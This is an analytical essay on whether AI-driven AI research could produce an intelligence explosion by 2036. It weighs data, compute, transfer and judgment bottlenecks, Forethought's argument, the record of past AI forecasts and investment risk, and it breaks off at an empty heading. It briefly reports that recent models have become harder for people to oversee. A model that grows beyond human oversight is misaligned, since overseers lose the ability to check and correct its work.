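Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* shows roughly how much work has no public score. The 29 benchmarks it maps cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs, or about 5%. They reach 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but 9 of 62 in education. Mercor sells training data and evaluations, so it benefits from pointing out gaps, and the map leaves out the labs' private environments. Still, the uneven coverage fits what Barber and Denain heard.

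Some AI research is easy to score and some is not. Suppliers already sell tasks from the easily scored part, such as training a small language model to a target as fast as possible. Lambert accepts that agents can lower a model's test loss without human help, but points to a long-standing gap between how accurate a model is on paper and how productive people find it.

### Do skills carry over to unscored work?

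The most common sceptical claim is that reinforcement learning improves the skills it scores and not much else. The writer Thane Ruthenis predicted this in 2025, and Lambert worries about it too. Some people who think an explosion is possible share the worry, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that generalization from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited. A founder who spoke to Barber and Denain said that math tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

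*SPADE*, however, cites several studies in which training on many varied environments improved generalization, including one that used 400 hand-built environments. But transfer is easiest to measure on other scored tasks, so these results are weaker evidence about work that no program can grade. In Epoch AI's November test, two models with nearly equal ECI scores finished 17 points apart on the organization's own work, which suggests that much still fails to transfer.

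If transfer between skills stays weak, a lab can still train each skill directly. Forethought suggests recording researchers' screens or building environments that cover most of the tasks in AI research. At $2,000 per task, a thousand tasks for each of Anthropic's 378 categories of research work would cost $756 million, less than the $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year. Money is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. But the lab would also need a grader that judges whether a model chose the right problem, and nobody has shown how to write one that does this well.

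### Learning on the job and from few examples

A frozen model keeps nothing from a day's work unless it writes notes or the company retrains it. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough for human-level AI. One missing ability they list is continual learning, which means learning from experience throughout use without losing older skills.

Models can learn a good deal within a single session from the text they are given. Forethought considers this much more efficient than training, but less flexible than human learning and unable to work over similarly long periods. A lab can also collect a year of research logs and train the next model on them. The model then learns the lessons months late, but every copy has them, whereas a human researcher has to teach colleagues one at a time. Freezing a model's weights after training seems more likely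 to slow AI-driven AI research than to stop it.

The need for huge numbers of examples may be the more serious weakness. According to Forethought, language models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 30 years takes in about 220 million words, so a model trained on 100,000 times as much would use about 22 trillion.

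Needing many examples to learn matters little for skills with plentiful examples, such as coding, but it could matter a great deal for research judgment about the largest training runs. A person might learn a lot from watching ten of these runs. If a model needed a thousand and its lab did four a year, the runs would take 250 years, unless small experiments could teach the same lessons.

### Training on AI-made data

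With new human text running short, labs increasingly train on material that AI produces. This can make models narrower, because rare facts can disappear while common material survives. For example, a fact might appear in one of every 1,000 documents. If a model learns this rate exactly and writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If each generation trains only on the documents of the one before, the chance that the fact has disappeared rises to about 73% after five rounds.

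Labs can avoid much of this by keeping the original human text in the training data. Forethought notes that, with current methods, training only on AI-made data often works less well than training on a mixture that includes some human data. Genewein and colleagues think that if models train on answers improved by search, as AlphaZero did, the shortage of data might slow progress without stopping it.

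Genewein and colleagues also discuss a more radical doubt, the "abstraction barrier" hypothesis that models trained on human writing can combine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. They find it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. Such a model would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation.

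The recent mathematical proofs don't settle whether the hypothesis is true, because people had already framed the questions. The hypothesis might also matter less for AI research than for physics, because a lab can test a new idea about learning on its own chips, while a new concept in physics needs slow tests against the physical world.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

If training works best on scored tasks, AI might keep getting better at the measurable parts of AI research while its other abilities lag. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow capability AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad capability that makes it useful in the rest of the economy. In their model, only narrow capability feeds back into AI progress, so a weakness in broad capability doesn't slow the feedback loop.

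Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on the pass-through, the percentage by which it rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. In their model, broad capability accelerates if

power of A in the growth equation + percentage change in pass-through per 1% rise in A > 1.

Suppose the power on A, algorithmic efficiency, is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates by itself, but the pass-through falls by 0.3% for each 1% rise in efficiency. The sum of 1.2 and −0.3 is 0.9. Once efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, its growth rate is four times what it was at the start, while the growth rate of broad capability is half what it was.

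Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They picture AI solving old mathematical puzzles and finding new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stays slow. The ECI is built from benchmarks, so it could then show an explosion even if most work had changed much less.

The narrow loop could also stall if AI can improve only some of the processes that training depends on, because the remaining processes would limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run more efficiently, and less with developing new architectures.

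While trying to raise benchmark scores, a narrow system could discover a way to learn from few examples or to keep learning while in use, which might fix the broad weakness. A METR note that shares two authors with the paper reviews the possible bottlenecks, including data and narrow skills. It does not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and it does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

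### Forethought's reply

Forethought's September 2026 essay bases its argument on that possibility. It looks for data shortages that could stop a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms without more chips. It concludes that such shortages would slow the explosion but not prevent it.

| Possible bottleneck | The worry | Forethought's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Past progress used ever more data. | Better algorithms reach the same level with less, and experiments can reuse the same data. |
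| Quality of data | Above expert level, there is no better human work to copy. | AI can set problems that are harder to solve than to check, and can think longer to produce better examples. |
| New methods | AI knows today's methods from millions of human texts, and its own inventions come with none. | AI can write the missing material, at a cost. |
| Data about other jobs | Today's AI needs vast numbers of examples of each job. | AI will have found a learning algorithm that needs no more than a person does. |

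Forethought uses the term "paradigm tax" for the disadvantage AI models would have in working with new methods. Models have learned about the Transformer from countless tutorials, discussions and programs, but a single paper about its replacement would teach them much less. AI could therefore match human researchers on today's methods, invent better ones and then be worse than people at using them. A lab would have to produce a lot of varied teaching material for each invention or avoid promising ideas.

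The quality problem could be larger, because better data may account for much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. Companies have improved data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good examples. If improving data gets harder above the level of the best experts, forecasts based on past progress overestimate future progress, and Forethought says this includes its own.

Forethought's main reply is that these handicaps slow every step by about the same proportion. In its example, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step took 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second a month and a half. Progress would be slower but would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

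The last row of the table depends on the difference between a trained model and the algorithm that trained it. A network that AlphaZero trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters, and people now use it to study string theory. Forethought therefore expects that a sample-efficient algorithm, one that learns from few examples, would work elsewhere even if AI found it entirely inside a data center. A lab could check this by developing such an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then testing whether it can learn computer games or accounting software.

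With such an algorithm, the remaining data would be quick to collect. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Firms may refuse to share what gives them an advantage, but Forethought expects exclusive deals and competition to overcome most of this reluctance within about a year.

The transfer argument is somewhat persuasive, but its three examples are all successes, and many more learning methods have worked in one field and failed in others. Testing methods on varied tasks would help researchers find one that transfers, if any of them does.

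### Does the reply assume what it needs to prove?

According to Forethought, an AI that is superhuman at research finds a better learning algorithm. But today's methods, which need many examples, first have to produce an AI good enough to start the explosion. A reader of the essay similarly suggested that keeping good research judgment while the field changes may require learning from few examples. In that case, a self-sustaining acceleration might be impossible until AI already has roughly the learning ability it is supposed to discover.

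Forethought avoids a circular argument by treating the period before the explosion separately. It says that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, especially if skills from reinforcement learning transfer badly. It also expects that people will at first keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data. An AI working alone would have to make up for its weakness in those parts with constant testing and enormous amounts of thought. The essay's argument therefore shows only that a lack of data probably wouldn't stop an explosion once one had begun, which is a weaker claim than its title.

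AI trained with current methods might find a better learning algorithm even without good judgment, because the search has a clear score. A lab can give each candidate algorithm the same small amount of data and measure how well it performs on new tasks. AI already does well on problems that can be scored this way. Evolution found the human learning algorithm without judgment, though it took an immense number of trials.

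Compute is again the difficulty, because a method that works in a small model still needs testing in large ones. Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved, so past progress offers little guidance. Labs could measure this by keeping the training data the same for several years and reporting how much more models learn from it with each new method. If AI agents steadily improved that measure, it would be strong evidence that the narrow loop can fix its own main weakness.

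### If feedback can't keep up

In Google DeepMind's June 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues write that self-improvement could fizzle out fairly quickly. One reason they give is the Evaluation Problem, which is that feedback can't scale as fast as the AI. They think the resources needed for each further round could also grow explosively. They treat both as open questions, and still find it plausible that AI will speed up research until it meets some other limit.

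This bears on Forethought's claim that the handicap is the same at every step. Suppose three steps would otherwise last 12, 6 and 3 months. If the handicap makes each step 50% longer, they last 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress accelerates as before. If it instead makes the first step two times as long, the second four times and the third eight times, each step lasts 24 months and progress does not accelerate.

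The handicap could plausibly grow because fewer people can check AI's work as it becomes more capable, and benchmarks already stop being useful sooner than they used to. But better models also build better tests, so this isn't inevitable. Labs could track which effect is stronger by recording how much expert time and computing it takes to produce one reliable training task that their newest model can't yet solve. Forethought's reply holds only if those requirements grow no faster than AI's ability to meet them.

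## The record of hype, disappointment and underestimated progress

The argument from history is about obstacles that researchers haven't thought of yet, unlike the ones described so far. Several times since the 1950s, people have taken a real advance in AI for the start of rapid progress to human ability or beyond, and the work has then run into a difficulty that few of them expected. Today's advance looks similar, so it will probably run into one too.

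People can make this argument without identifying the difficulty, so showing that labs will have enough chips or data doesn't refute it. But its strength then depends entirely on how similar the cases are.

### From demonstration to let-down

Machine translation went through the whole cycle in twelve years:

1. A striking demonstration. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University had a computer translate more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar.
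2. Extrapolation. The project's leader thought that computers might be translating in important fields within three to five years.
3. Investment. American government agencies spent about $20 million on the research.
4. Use on messy work. Ordinary text has far more than 250 words, and the right translation of many of them depends on what the passage is about.
5. Let-down. In 1966 an official committee concluded that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at twice the cost of people. Most of the funding stopped.

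The rest of AI took a similar course. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, whose program could prove theorems in logic, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. But their programs searched through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten choices at each step, there are 1,000 sequences of three steps and ten billion sequences of ten. The mathematician James Lighthill stressed this problem in a critical report for Britain's research council in 1973, and funding fell sharply in Britain and the United States. People now call such a period an "AI winter".

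In the 1980s the excitement was about expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of rules that engineers had collected from human specialists. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it millions of dollars. Other companies rushed to build their own, and Japan began a ten-year national project to build computers that could reason and converse. But expert systems failed on cases their rules didn't cover, and every new rule made them harder to maintain. The market for the specialized computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

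The latest disappointment came in 2024 and 2025, when people began to doubt that larger models would keep getting much better. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reportedly fell short of the company's hopes. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that much larger training runs had not produced very large improvements. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* listed further signs of trouble, including low returns for businesses and no surge in new products.

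This time, people were disappointed even though progress had not slowed. Greenblatt also found that time horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 before that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

### Two forecasts of an early runaway

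In 1993 the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The thirty years ended in 2023, when the best models still made elementary mistakes and could not do research alone. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

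AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much easier to score because it describes events month by month. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed scenario could be. Its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

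AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the project's AI 2027 scenario. By August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70% to 90%. The table combines these estimates with later figures, some from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| What AI 2027 or its timeline model predicted | What happened |
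|---|---|
| 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earning $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Probably ahead of this |
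| Models complete three-week tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Far behind: 6 to 27 hours |
| Full coding automation, then superintelligence, in 2027 | Not yet due |

The row on software research relies on METR's November assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

The row on task length shows the opposite. The predicted horizon was three working weeks, or about 120 hours. Todd thinks a horizon of six hours by the end of the year is on track, while an extrapolation from ECI scores that Naam cites already gives 27 hours for September. The prediction is therefore four to twenty times too long. On work inside OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that the scenario's horizons are more than 100 times too long. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn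 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

AI 2027's predictions have therefore held up well on revenue and on how much AI speeds up research, but poorly on how reliably models handle long tasks. Its main prediction remains untested, as does Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, which *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks as pending.

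An error in pace matters less for a deadline of 2036 than for one of 2027. The scenario covers about 2.7 years, and the end of 2036 is 11.7 years after its publication, so events could move at slightly less than a quarter of the scenario's pace and still reach its ending in time. But the gradings cover only the years before the explosion, so they can't show whether that ending would follow.

The scenario's writers have also changed their minds often. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had expected slower progress, says the writers moved toward its view during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. News from a single quarter shifted the forecast by more than a year, so news from the next quarter might shift it back.

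### One forecast of a plateau

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) predicted the opposite in March 2025, that language models would keep improving but in ways that mattered less and less. The forecast is unusually specific, and much of it can already be checked.

| Prediction | Result by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and its successors bring only subtle improvements | No very large jump at GPT-5, then faster progress | Wrong after GPT-5 |
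| Reinforcement learning does not generalize far beyond easily checked work | Little progress on the hardest work to check | Largely right so far |
| AI probably beats the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | 40% at that point, 94% by September 2026 | Right, but about nine months early |
| Longer reasoning probably does not "solve" mathematics | A mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI settled hundreds of other open problems | Wrong in spirit |
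| Software agents break down on complex projects | Agents finish some projects that would take experts months | Wrong where checking is easy |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself prove misleading | False for mathematics, true of Epoch AI's test with new training techniques | Mixed |
| Models are still only useful tools in the 2030s | Not yet due | Open |

The results on agents and hard-to-check work come mainly from Ryan Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written in April. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller gap between easy-to-check and hard-to-check work. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), models could handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's test set if the results were easy to check, while Greenblatt had expected about four times as long.

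Ruthenis therefore correctly predicted where AI would be weak but underestimated how much it could do elsewhere. Ruthenis also warned that the rest of the forecast might not hold if AI solved mathematics. Plenty of mathematics remains unsolved, but AI has come close enough that the predictions that have not yet expired deserve less confidence than they did in 2025.

Even if they hold, they don't rule out an explosion by 2036. Ruthenis expected someone to find a better approach than today's language models between roughly 2030 and 2040, and thought superhuman AI would follow very quickly. About two-thirds of that period falls before the end of 2036. Ruthenis disagrees with AI 2027 partly about which kind of AI would take off.

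### Forecasters who were too slow

Scoring two well-known forecasts leaves room for cherry-picking. Larger groups of forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. In 2022 a tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened:

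| Outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A year after that gold-level result, several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The four outcomes all followed from language models improving faster than people expected, so they are not independent surprises.

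Predictions about mathematics were even less accurate. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had argued that AI could reach human level by 2030, but even he had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

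Forecasters have predicted AI milestones both too early and too late. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys of AI researchers. Respondents in 2016 predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Respondents in 2022 gave dates that were too late for all nine milestones that had been reached when Alexander wrote. He suspects that many people name a distance that sounds reasonable whatever the year, such as "six years away", and look wise or foolish depending on when the advance comes. Vinge's thirty-year forecast fits Charles Platt's old observation that predictions tend to put transformative AI about thirty years away.

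Forecasts for 2025 alone were also fairly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. The forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model scored 81%. The main exception was a cybersecurity benchmark, where Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was 20 points too low.

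Forecasting errors grew again in 2026, even among people who study AI full time. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes how Ajeya Cotra's January forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative by February.

The most relevant underestimate is Greenblatt's, because it relied on the same bottlenecks that skeptics describe. Greenblatt expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. In April, Greenblatt thought AI made engineers at the leading companies about 1.6 times as fast but, because of those bottlenecks, made overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. In November, METR estimated that progress was about 2 times as fast, of which Lifland and colleagues attribute 1.7 times to AI. That 70% gain is two to five times as large as the 15% to 30% Greenblatt expected.

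The April estimate may still have been accurate in April, and the top of Greenblatt's range matches the bottom of METR's. But although the list of bottlenecks was correct, the forecast of how quickly AI's contribution would grow was not.

### How far these errors generalize

This record does not show that people who expect an explosion are right. The tournament forecasters who were most accurate on short-term questions did not differ consistently from the others in their views about long-term risks. Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

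Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend. For AI, continuing the trend means fast progress, at ten or perhaps twenty ECI points a year. An explosion would require at least fifty points a year, so it would break the trend.

The same forecasters overestimated two climate technologies. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Physical technology may be easier to overestimate than software, which matters for any path to an intelligence explosion that needs new factories and power plants.

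### Are the old cases comparable?

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) defends starting from skepticism, because extraordinary events are rare and the largest transformation in history would be extraordinary. How much skepticism the history of AI justifies depends on what counts as a failure. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events that haven't happened yet, puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. If the two AI winters are the failures, the chance that the current wave produces an intelligence explosion is 1 in 4. If each of the seven decades since 1956 is a failure, the chance for the next decade is 1 in 9. Neither number is a serious forecast, but both are too high to dismiss.

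The record would also be one-sided whatever the odds of an intelligence explosion, because it would probably happen only once. Anyone asking whether it is about to start will therefore see only past failures.

The biggest difference from earlier waves is that AI now contributes to its own development. Expert systems did not write their successors, and no program of the 1960s measurably sped up AI research, but today's models do both. AI also has paying customers now, whereas early research depended heavily on a few government agencies that could end it with one decision.

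But today's AI does resemble earlier AI. In the 1960s, programs did well on small, tidy problems and failed on large ones. Models now do best where a program can check the answer, and they failed when Kirgis and colleagues gave them open-ended research. People are also extrapolating from a real advance again. Cotra writes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) takes that possibility seriously in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but worries that some people are treating it as the baseline.

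Forecasters are also still finding obstacles they had overlooked. Until 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model left out the time a lab needs to retrain its AI models with new algorithms. Adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts, and the team wrote that it might have missed similar factors.

Past disappointments delayed progress without stopping it. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, about thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. Machine translation became an everyday tool about fifty years after the Georgetown demonstration. Researchers invented the LSTM in 1997, when neural networks were out of fashion. So history gives little reason to think AI will never reach the predicted abilities, but a ten-year delay would be enough to prevent an explosion by 2036. The doubts of 2024 and 2025 caused no visible delay, which makes it somewhat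 harder to assume a long one.

### Could a loss of confidence slow the loop?

A drop in investment could also start a new AI winter. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026).

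Existing chips keep running when share prices fall, so a fall slows AI research only if companies can no longer raise the money for new chips. That risk has grown because companies are spending more than their businesses bring in. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow.

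So far, investors have kept funding AI companies. Two weeks after the fall in November, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

A crash could happen even if the technology doesn't disappoint. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* points out that AI could transform the economy while the companies that build it fail to make enough money, because cheap open models limit what they can charge. Revenue has been stronger than that argument suggests. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July.

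A commenter on the bubble essay estimated that a crash might leave the largest training runs of 2031 with a third of the compute they would otherwise have. Stronger companies such as Google would survive and could hire the researchers and take over the half-built data centers of those that failed. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute, a threefold reduction would lower scores by about seven points, or eight to nine months of progress at ten points a year.

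A long slump would do more damage. If training compute grew by a factor of 1.5 a year for three years instead of 4.5, it would end up 27 times smaller than it would have been, a loss of about 21 points, or two years of progress. The loss would be larger if the best new algorithms help only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. The loss would also be delayed, because data centers take a year or two to build and most of those already under construction would still open. A crash in 2027 would do little to stop an explosion that began in 2028, but it could delay one due in 2035 until after the deadline.

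## Whether the bottlenecks could last until 2036

A bottleneck that slows AI research today will prevent an intelligence explosion by 2036 only if it lasts until then or another takes its place. Companies are trying to remove all the known bottlenecks, increasingly with AI's help.

Small differences in how the pace of progress changes lead to large differences in total progress over a decade. The table starts in 2027 with METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. It measures progress by how many years it would have taken at the earlier pace.

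| What happens to the pace | Progress by the end of 2036 | First year with at least five years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at twice the earlier pace | 20 years | None |
| It doubles every five years | 40 years | 2034 |
| It doubles every two years | 150 years | 2030 |
| It doubles every year | About 2,000 years | 2029 |

If the pace of AI progress took five years to double, it would seem fairly steady from one year to the next. But by 2034 it would bring five years of progress in one, enough for the mildest intelligence explosion if the acceleration was self-sustaining. To rule out even that, bottlenecks would have to keep self-sustaining acceleration from ever raising the pace to two and a half times today's.

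### How quickly relief is coming

Labs can ease the compute shortage by buying more chips and by improving algorithms so that the same chips run more experiments. At recent growth rates, a lab whose research compute kept up with its training compute could run about 13 times as many experiments each year as the year before on models of a fixed capability. But it could run no more experiments on models that are a fixed fraction of the size of its largest model, because its largest model would be growing too. AI progress therefore relieves the shortage quickly if small experiments are enough, but barely at all if experiments have to grow with the largest models.

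**Experiment time.** The longest experiments have been getting longer, but Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest training runs will stop lengthening by around 2027. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing threefold a year, a model that takes 90 days to train today would take 30 days in one year, ten in two years and just over three in three years. However, a lab that chose shorter runs would gain less from each.

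Judgment is quickly becoming less of a bottleneck on small research tasks with a clear target. Even the slower of the trends in *TasteVal*, which tracks the quality of models' final results, would bring eight doublings in a decade if it continued. There is no comparable trend for choosing problems. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 15 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. If that is right, more training on ordinary research would help less than the *TasteVal* trend suggests.

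AI progress makes checking models' work easier in some ways and harder in others. A researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that human time stops being a constraint once a model can rank its own answers. Stronger models catch more errors, but Chan and colleagues report that recent generations have become harder for people to oversee.

**Data.** Internet text is running short, but AI can already build simple training environments for less than 1/400 of what suppliers charge for a typical task. Although models learn less from these environments, the data shortage should still ease sooner for AI research than for fields such as biology, where feedback is slow.

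AI progress therefore helps most with data and with judgment on well-defined tasks. It helps least with running large experiments, choosing problems and checking open-ended work, so these bottlenecks are the most likely to last until 2036.

Skeptics need only one bottleneck to last until 2036. If each of the five had a 20% chance of lasting that long, and the chances were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. If either all of them lasted or none did, the chance would be 20%. The actual figure is probably in between, because some bottlenecks would ease together and others wouldn't. A model with better research judgment would waste fewer experiments and catch more mistakes, but it couldn't speed up the construction of power plants.

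*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a skeptical essay, argues that such bottlenecks are "structural, not incidental" and that people are too quick to assume AI will find a way around them. Its example is the Indian drug industry, which got around Western research bottlenecks in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper ways to make drugs, but only after years of trials, regulation and adjustment. The example is good evidence against an overnight transformation, but a workaround that takes several years could still arrive well before 2036. The essay's doubts are mainly about the wider economy in this decade, which ends six years before 2036.

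### When spending can't keep multiplying

Compute growth seems likely to slow first, because it depends on spending that cannot keep growing at its current rate. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at up to about $740 billion for 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that they spent about $410 billion in 2025. If their spending kept growing at that rate, about 1.8-fold a year, the four companies would spend almost $8 trillion in 2030. By 2033 they would spend more than the current annual output of the United States, roughly $30 trillion.

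So far, revenue has helped to justify the spending. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share grew. AI progress can thus relieve the compute shortage, since revenue from better models pays for more chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had passed $100 billion a year by July 2026, and two more years of eightfold growth would take it to $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of American output.

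Companies also have to order chips and buildings before they know what they will earn. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "I can't buy $1 trillion a year of compute in 2027", even though he partly wondered whether revenue might keep growing tenfold. A company that buys compute for tenfold growth and gets fivefold has twice as much as it can use. Amodei argued that this mistake, or mistiming the growth by a single year, could bankrupt the company. The risk grows with the size of the order and the wait for delivery, and Epoch AI expects lengthening lead times to slow the growth of compute.

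Electricity sets a similar limit. Suppose the largest training run draws one gigawatt today, and chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year and runs stayed the same length, the largest run in 2030 would need over 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of all the electricity the United States uses. Chip supply is also hard to expand quickly, because an advanced factory takes four to five years to build. Most of the chips made in 2030 will therefore come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

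These bottlenecks could slow the growth of compute without stopping it. A company that bought the same number of chips every year would double its stock in the second year, increase it by half in the third and still increase it by 11% in the tenth, ignoring chips that wear out. But if growth in training compute slowed from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold to maintain the same overall pace.

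An explosion in the 2030s would therefore have to rely more on software than an explosion in the next few years would. But it would start with far more chips than labs have today, and a lab that already had enough chips for its experiments might not need its supply to keep multiplying.

### Davidson's three stages

Davidson's reading of METR's assessment, from November 18, 2026, separates the conclusion that AI will soon do all AI research from the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. People often merge the two.

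Davidson made a strong update toward early automation. AI was already speeding up research much more than Davidson had expected, and it was also improving faster. The update toward an explosion was only moderate, because that depends on a feedback loop with three stages:

1. Better models supply more research labor. Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of earlier progress, and Davidson would have expected much less extra labor from a rise of that size. This stage now looks much stronger.
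2. More labor produces more total research effort. The doubling counts only against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, so this stage looks just slightly stronger.
3. More effort produces better models. Some of the speed-up in late 2025 probably came from progress getting easier, so this stage looks a bit stronger too.

Doubting AI's contribution removes only part of the update. If AI supplied little of the extra labor, either research paid off better than before, which strengthens the third stage, or another input, such as hiring or compute for experiments, grew unusually fast. The second explanation fits the skeptics' case best, but outsiders can't easily test it because of Anthropic's redactions.

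In the first version of the argument, published on November 12, Davidson wrote that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views. In a revision six days later, Davidson claimed only that it counted against the most extreme one. Davidson thinks the question of an explosion "could still go either way" and that full automation would speed up progress even without self-sustaining acceleration. In the first version, Davidson estimated that speed-up at two to three times.

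Evidence that AI will automate research early makes an intelligence explosion by 2036 more likely, even if it doesn't change estimates of how strong the feedback loop is. If AI takes over all the research in 2028, a shortage of compute has to hold back an explosion for eight years while a huge AI workforce looks for ways around it. If AI takes over in 2034, the shortage has to hold it back for only two years.

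### What forecasters and researchers expect

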